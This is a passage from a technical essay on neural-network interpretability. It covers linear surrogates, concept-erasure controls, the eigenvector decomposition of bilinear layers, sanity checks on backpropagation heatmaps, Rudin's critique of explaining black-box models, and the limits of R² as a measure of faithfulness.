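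Directions found from labels alone can also look meaningful. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) removed one direction from the raw pixels of small face photographs to stop linear classifiers from detecting glasses, and the edit added a faint pair of glasses to every face.

Belrose and Rigg report neither a random control nor one based on labels. Three further comparisons would show how much their result depends on the network:

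- delete the directions of a linear classifier trained on the labels, removing the same amount of variation;
- delete the directions of a surrogate fitted to a second network, trained on the same data from different initial weights;
- delete the directions of a surrogate fitted to the network before training.

If the first two do as much damage as the network's own surrogate, the surrogate has found features of the data that the network also uses. That would still be true of the network, but we could have said so without fitting a surrogate to it. The second comparison would also test the conjecture that networks share a linear model, since that conjecture predicts equal damage.

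A more decisive experiment would compare two networks with a known difference. One could train the first on digits with a faint mark in the corner of every 3, and the second on the same digits with the mark placed at random. If the surrogates describe the networks, only the first network's surrogate should have a large coefficient for the corner, even when both are fitted on the same input distribution.

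Deleting directions inside a network, instead of from its inputs, has the further problem that the network can rebuild the deleted information. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to delete the direction for an object's spatial extent. The variance explained by a linear readout of that property fell from 90% to zero. One attention step later, the model had rebuilt the property from other information, and it was nearly as readable as without the deletion. The edit still had about five times the effect of a control edit. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), a study of image classifiers, likewise warns that successful linear deletion doesn't show that a decision has stopped relying on a cue.

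### Bilinear layers need no surrogate

Choosing a network that already has a simple algebraic form avoids the question of how well a surrogate fits it. A bilinear layer computes two linear functions of its input and multiplies them entry by entry, (Wx) ⊙ (Vx), with no activation function. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) shows how to decompose such a layer exactly from its weights.

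Each hidden unit returns (w·x)(v·x), which is a sum of products of pairs of inputs. Any weighted sum of units, such as a class score, is too, so one can write it as xᵀQx. The entries Q_ij and Q_ji multiply the same pair of inputs, and replacing both by their average makes Q symmetric without changing the output. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors qᵢ with real eigenvalues λᵢ, and the score becomes

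xᵀQx = Σ λᵢ(qᵢ·x)².

The decomposition has no cross terms, so each eigenvector's contribution doesn't depend on the others. For example, the product of two pixels, x₁x₂, becomes ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²)/4. One eigenvector detects when the pixels have the same sign, and the other detects when they have opposite signs.

On MNIST, only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were large, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. For the digit 5, the top two positive eigenvectors responded to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two responded to the lower part of the digit. On pictures of clothing, the eigenvectors responded to edges such as the gap between trouser legs. The top eigenvectors of networks trained from different random initial weights had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. Networks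 trained without added noise overfitted, which showed in their weights as eigenvectors concentrated on stray pixels.

Pearce and colleagues also checked the method on a task with a known answer. They trained a network to classify images by whether they resembled one particular picture of a 1 or its negative. The decomposition had one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector computed that resemblance. The same kind of test could be used on a linear surrogate, since it can distinguish a correct explanation from one that only looks plausible.

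They then built adversarial masks from the eigenvectors without running the network on any image. Adding a mask to the digits lowered accuracy far more than adding the same mask with its pixels shuffled. Shuffling controls for the size of the change, which it preserves exactly, but it also destroys the smooth shapes that digits are made of. A control mask computed from the labels would keep those shapes.

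The method is exact for only one layer at a time. In a deep network, the analyst must first find meaningful output directions, which Pearce and colleagues took from sparse autoencoders trained on data. An eigenvector is also not guaranteed to have a single meaning. Finally, the method requires a network with bilinear layers. Pearce and colleagues report that these perform nearly as well as the gated layers in current language models, but *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that deployed models still use gates with an activation, so a developer would have to train a bilinear model from scratch.

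The same eigenvector method works on Belrose and Rigg's quadratic approximations to ordinary networks, but the result is only as good as the fit. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) applies the algebra to a model's internal representations and extracts curved structures from them using weights alone, but leaves the test of deleting these structures to future work.

### Heatmaps that change the backward pass

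Heatmaps explain a single prediction by colouring the pixels that contributed to it. Some methods use the ordinary input gradient, while others change how the backward pass treats ReLUs, as LinBP does. Suppose a ReLU received z in the forward pass and a signal r reaches it in the backward pass. The methods differ in when they pass r on. The table applies each method's rule to the two-unit network from the section on linear approximation.

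| Rule | Passes r when | At (0, 0) | At (2, 0) | At (−2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backpropagation | z > 0 | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.2, 1.4) | (0, 0) |
| DeconvNet | r > 0 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Guided backpropagation | z > 0 and r > 0 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0) |
| LinBP | always | (−0.2, 1.4) | (−0.2, 1.4) | (−0.2, 1.4) |

DeconvNet and guided backpropagation discard negative signals, which makes their heatmaps cleaner but can also make them wrong. For example, at (2, 0), raising x₁ lowers the output, but both methods give x₁ a positive value.

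Adebayo and colleagues (2018) proposed checking whether a heatmap changes when you replace the network's weights with random ones, starting from the last layer. A map that stays the same can't explain the prediction, since the last layer determines which class the network predicts. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found that six methods besides guided backpropagation, including DeconvNet, had this problem on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Of the altered-backpropagation methods they tested, only DeepLIFT, which compares the input with a reference image, clearly passed. One of the failing methods produced almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph.

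Sixt and colleagues proved why the class has little influence on the results of several of these methods. The class determines only the signal that starts the backward pass. Because the methods keep only positive contributions, the pass multiplies this signal by one non-negative matrix after another, and under mild conditions the product of these matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which sends every starting signal in the same direction. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (2, 1) and (1, 2), which have a cosine of 0.8. After three multiplications, the vectors are (14, 13) and (13, 14), with a cosine of 0.997.

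The proof doesn't cover guided backpropagation, because discarding negative signals is not a matrix multiplication. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) offers an explanation that does. The active units are those whose weights point towards the image. Guided backpropagation adds up these weights, multiplied only by positive signals, so the sum also points towards the image. In a wide layer of random weights, the heatmap is approximately the image. Randomizing the weights in later layers therefore changes the heatmap little.

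Zheng and colleagues dispute the claim that such maps ignore the later layers. When they set most of the weights in those layers to zero, instead of randomising them, the maps lost much of their content. They propose reading the maps as the part of the image that the network carries forward, without treating the values as importance scores. In a trained VGG-16, for example, the maps kept the outline of a bird and lost the branches behind it. Reading the maps this way is more modest than using them to explain why the network chose one class over another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a checklist for reporting such methods, still uses guided backpropagation as its example of a method that fails the randomisation check.

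### What a LinBP gradient explains

LinBP should avoid this failure even though it ignores ReLU masks. Sixt and colleagues reject the idea that missing masks cause it. They attribute the failure to the loss of negative signals, which LinBP keeps. Its backward pass through the later layers uses the ordinary weights, so randomising the last layer would normally change the result. By Zheng and colleagues' reasoning, the result should not drift towards a copy of the image either, because LinBP includes the weights that point away from the image as well as those that point towards it.

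LinBP can pass the check and still be a poor explanation. If it skips every ReLU, the map for a class score is the same for all images, so it can't show why the network recognised one cat and missed another. If LinBP skips only the late ReLUs, the map varies between images but still includes contributions from units that were off, so it can give a pixel the wrong sign, as it does for x₁ at (0, 0) in the table.

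LinBP transfers well in attacks because its direction depends less on the details of the surrogate network, but explaining that network's decision may require those details, so success in attacks doesn't justify using LinBP for explanation. An analyst who still uses it can apply a test from Sixt and colleagues, which sends two random signals backward from the last layer and compares the resulting maps. If they are nearly parallel, a few directions dominate the product of the weight matrices and the LinBP map contains little information about the class.

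### Rudin's objection

All of these methods explain one model with a simpler one. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that this can't justify trust. A simple model that matched the network completely could replace it. If the match is incomplete, the simple model is wrong for some inputs, and the user may not know which. For example, a surrogate that agrees with the network 90% of the time explains one decision in ten incorrectly.

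A surrogate can also predict well while relying on different variables from the model it approximates. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had an effect after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear in the other variables. Because race is correlated with them, a linear model can use race to approximate the nonlinear effects it can't fit, even if COMPAS never uses race.

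How far this criticism applies depends on the input distribution used to fit the surrogate. For jointly Gaussian inputs, each coefficient of the closest linear fit equals the network's average slope for that input. An input that the network ignores has a slope of zero everywhere, so its coefficient is zero however strongly it correlates with the others. This advantage doesn't extend to real data or to the Gaussian mixture in Belrose and Rigg's MNIST experiments, where an unused pixel can get a nonzero coefficient because its values differ between classes.

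Dong and colleagues answer the first half of the objection by requiring the explanation to stay within a stated error δ of the network on every input. The two must then choose the same class wherever the network's top score leads by at least 2δ, so the user knows which decisions the explanation covers. A single linear map rarely stays that close for a useful δ. Their own piecewise linear models do, but they need so many pieces that Dong and colleagues compute them only for the inputs someone asks about. Much of Rudin's point therefore stands, since the explanation becomes faithful by becoming nearly as complicated as the network.

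A better defence is that a surrogate can be a source of hypotheses, such as "this network relies on these ten directions", which can then be tested by experiments on the network. The surrogate need not replace the network or certify its decisions, because confidence comes from the experiment and not from the surrogate's resemblance to the network. Rudin's criticism mainly concerns decisions in areas such as bail and medicine, and she accepts that opaque models can help in exploring data. She suggests calling such approximations "summary statistics" or "trends" instead of explanations, and these terms suit a table of average slopes well.

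For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends models that people can understand directly. Three rules based on age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 inputs. Such models are less of an option for photographs, where Rudin acknowledges that deep learning is far more accurate. Bilinear layers are an attempt to build some of this transparency into a neural network.

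### Whether a high R² means that a network is interpretable

R² is one minus the fraction of variance left unexplained, so a high value means that the surrogate's outputs are close to the network's on the chosen inputs. The coefficients may still mean nothing to a person. A linear fit to a wide ReLU network with random weights, no biases and centred Gaussian inputs explains about 73% of the network's variance, the same as for a single unit, but its templates are noise. Conversely, a bilinear layer can have a linear R² of zero under the same inputs even though its eigenvectors describe it completely.

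A linear surrogate that fits the network closely can also mispredict how the network responds to small changes. Consider f(x) = x + 0.1·sin(50x), with x drawn from a standard normal distribution. The closest linear fit is x, which explains 99.5% of the variance. But the slope of f is 1 + 5cos(50x), which is negative for 44% of inputs. For those inputs, a small increase in x lowers the output, but the surrogate predicts a rise. The variation of the network's Jacobian around its average is therefore worth reporting alongside R². If the Jacobian hardly varies, one set of coefficients describes the network's behaviour almost everywhere.

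*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) proposes a related check for transcoders, the sparse stand-ins for MLPs mentioned earlier. Olah trained transcoders to imitate a layer that computes absolute values. When one data point made up 5% of the training set, the transcoder developed a feature that detected that point, though the layer had no such feature. Adding a penalty for differences between the transcoder's and the layer's Jacobians removed the feature. Olah presents the result as preliminary, and expects that a perfect match would be undesirable in real models because their Jacobians contain side effects of packing many features into few units.

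*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a similar problem in transcoders that span several layers. In a small logical task with a known solution, the transcoders replaced a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same answers. A global linear surrogate does this by design, since it replaces all the layers with one multiplication. It can show which inputs affect the answer on average, but it doesn't represent the intermediate steps.

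R² also depends on the inputs used to measure it. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained transformers on tasks such as matching brackets, then simplified their internal representations with the SVD and with clustering. The simplified models followed the originals closely on data like the training set, but less closely on harder examples unlike it, where they sometimes did worse than the originals and sometimes better. When a simplified model did better, an analyst who trusted it would credit the original network with a general rule that the network had not learned.
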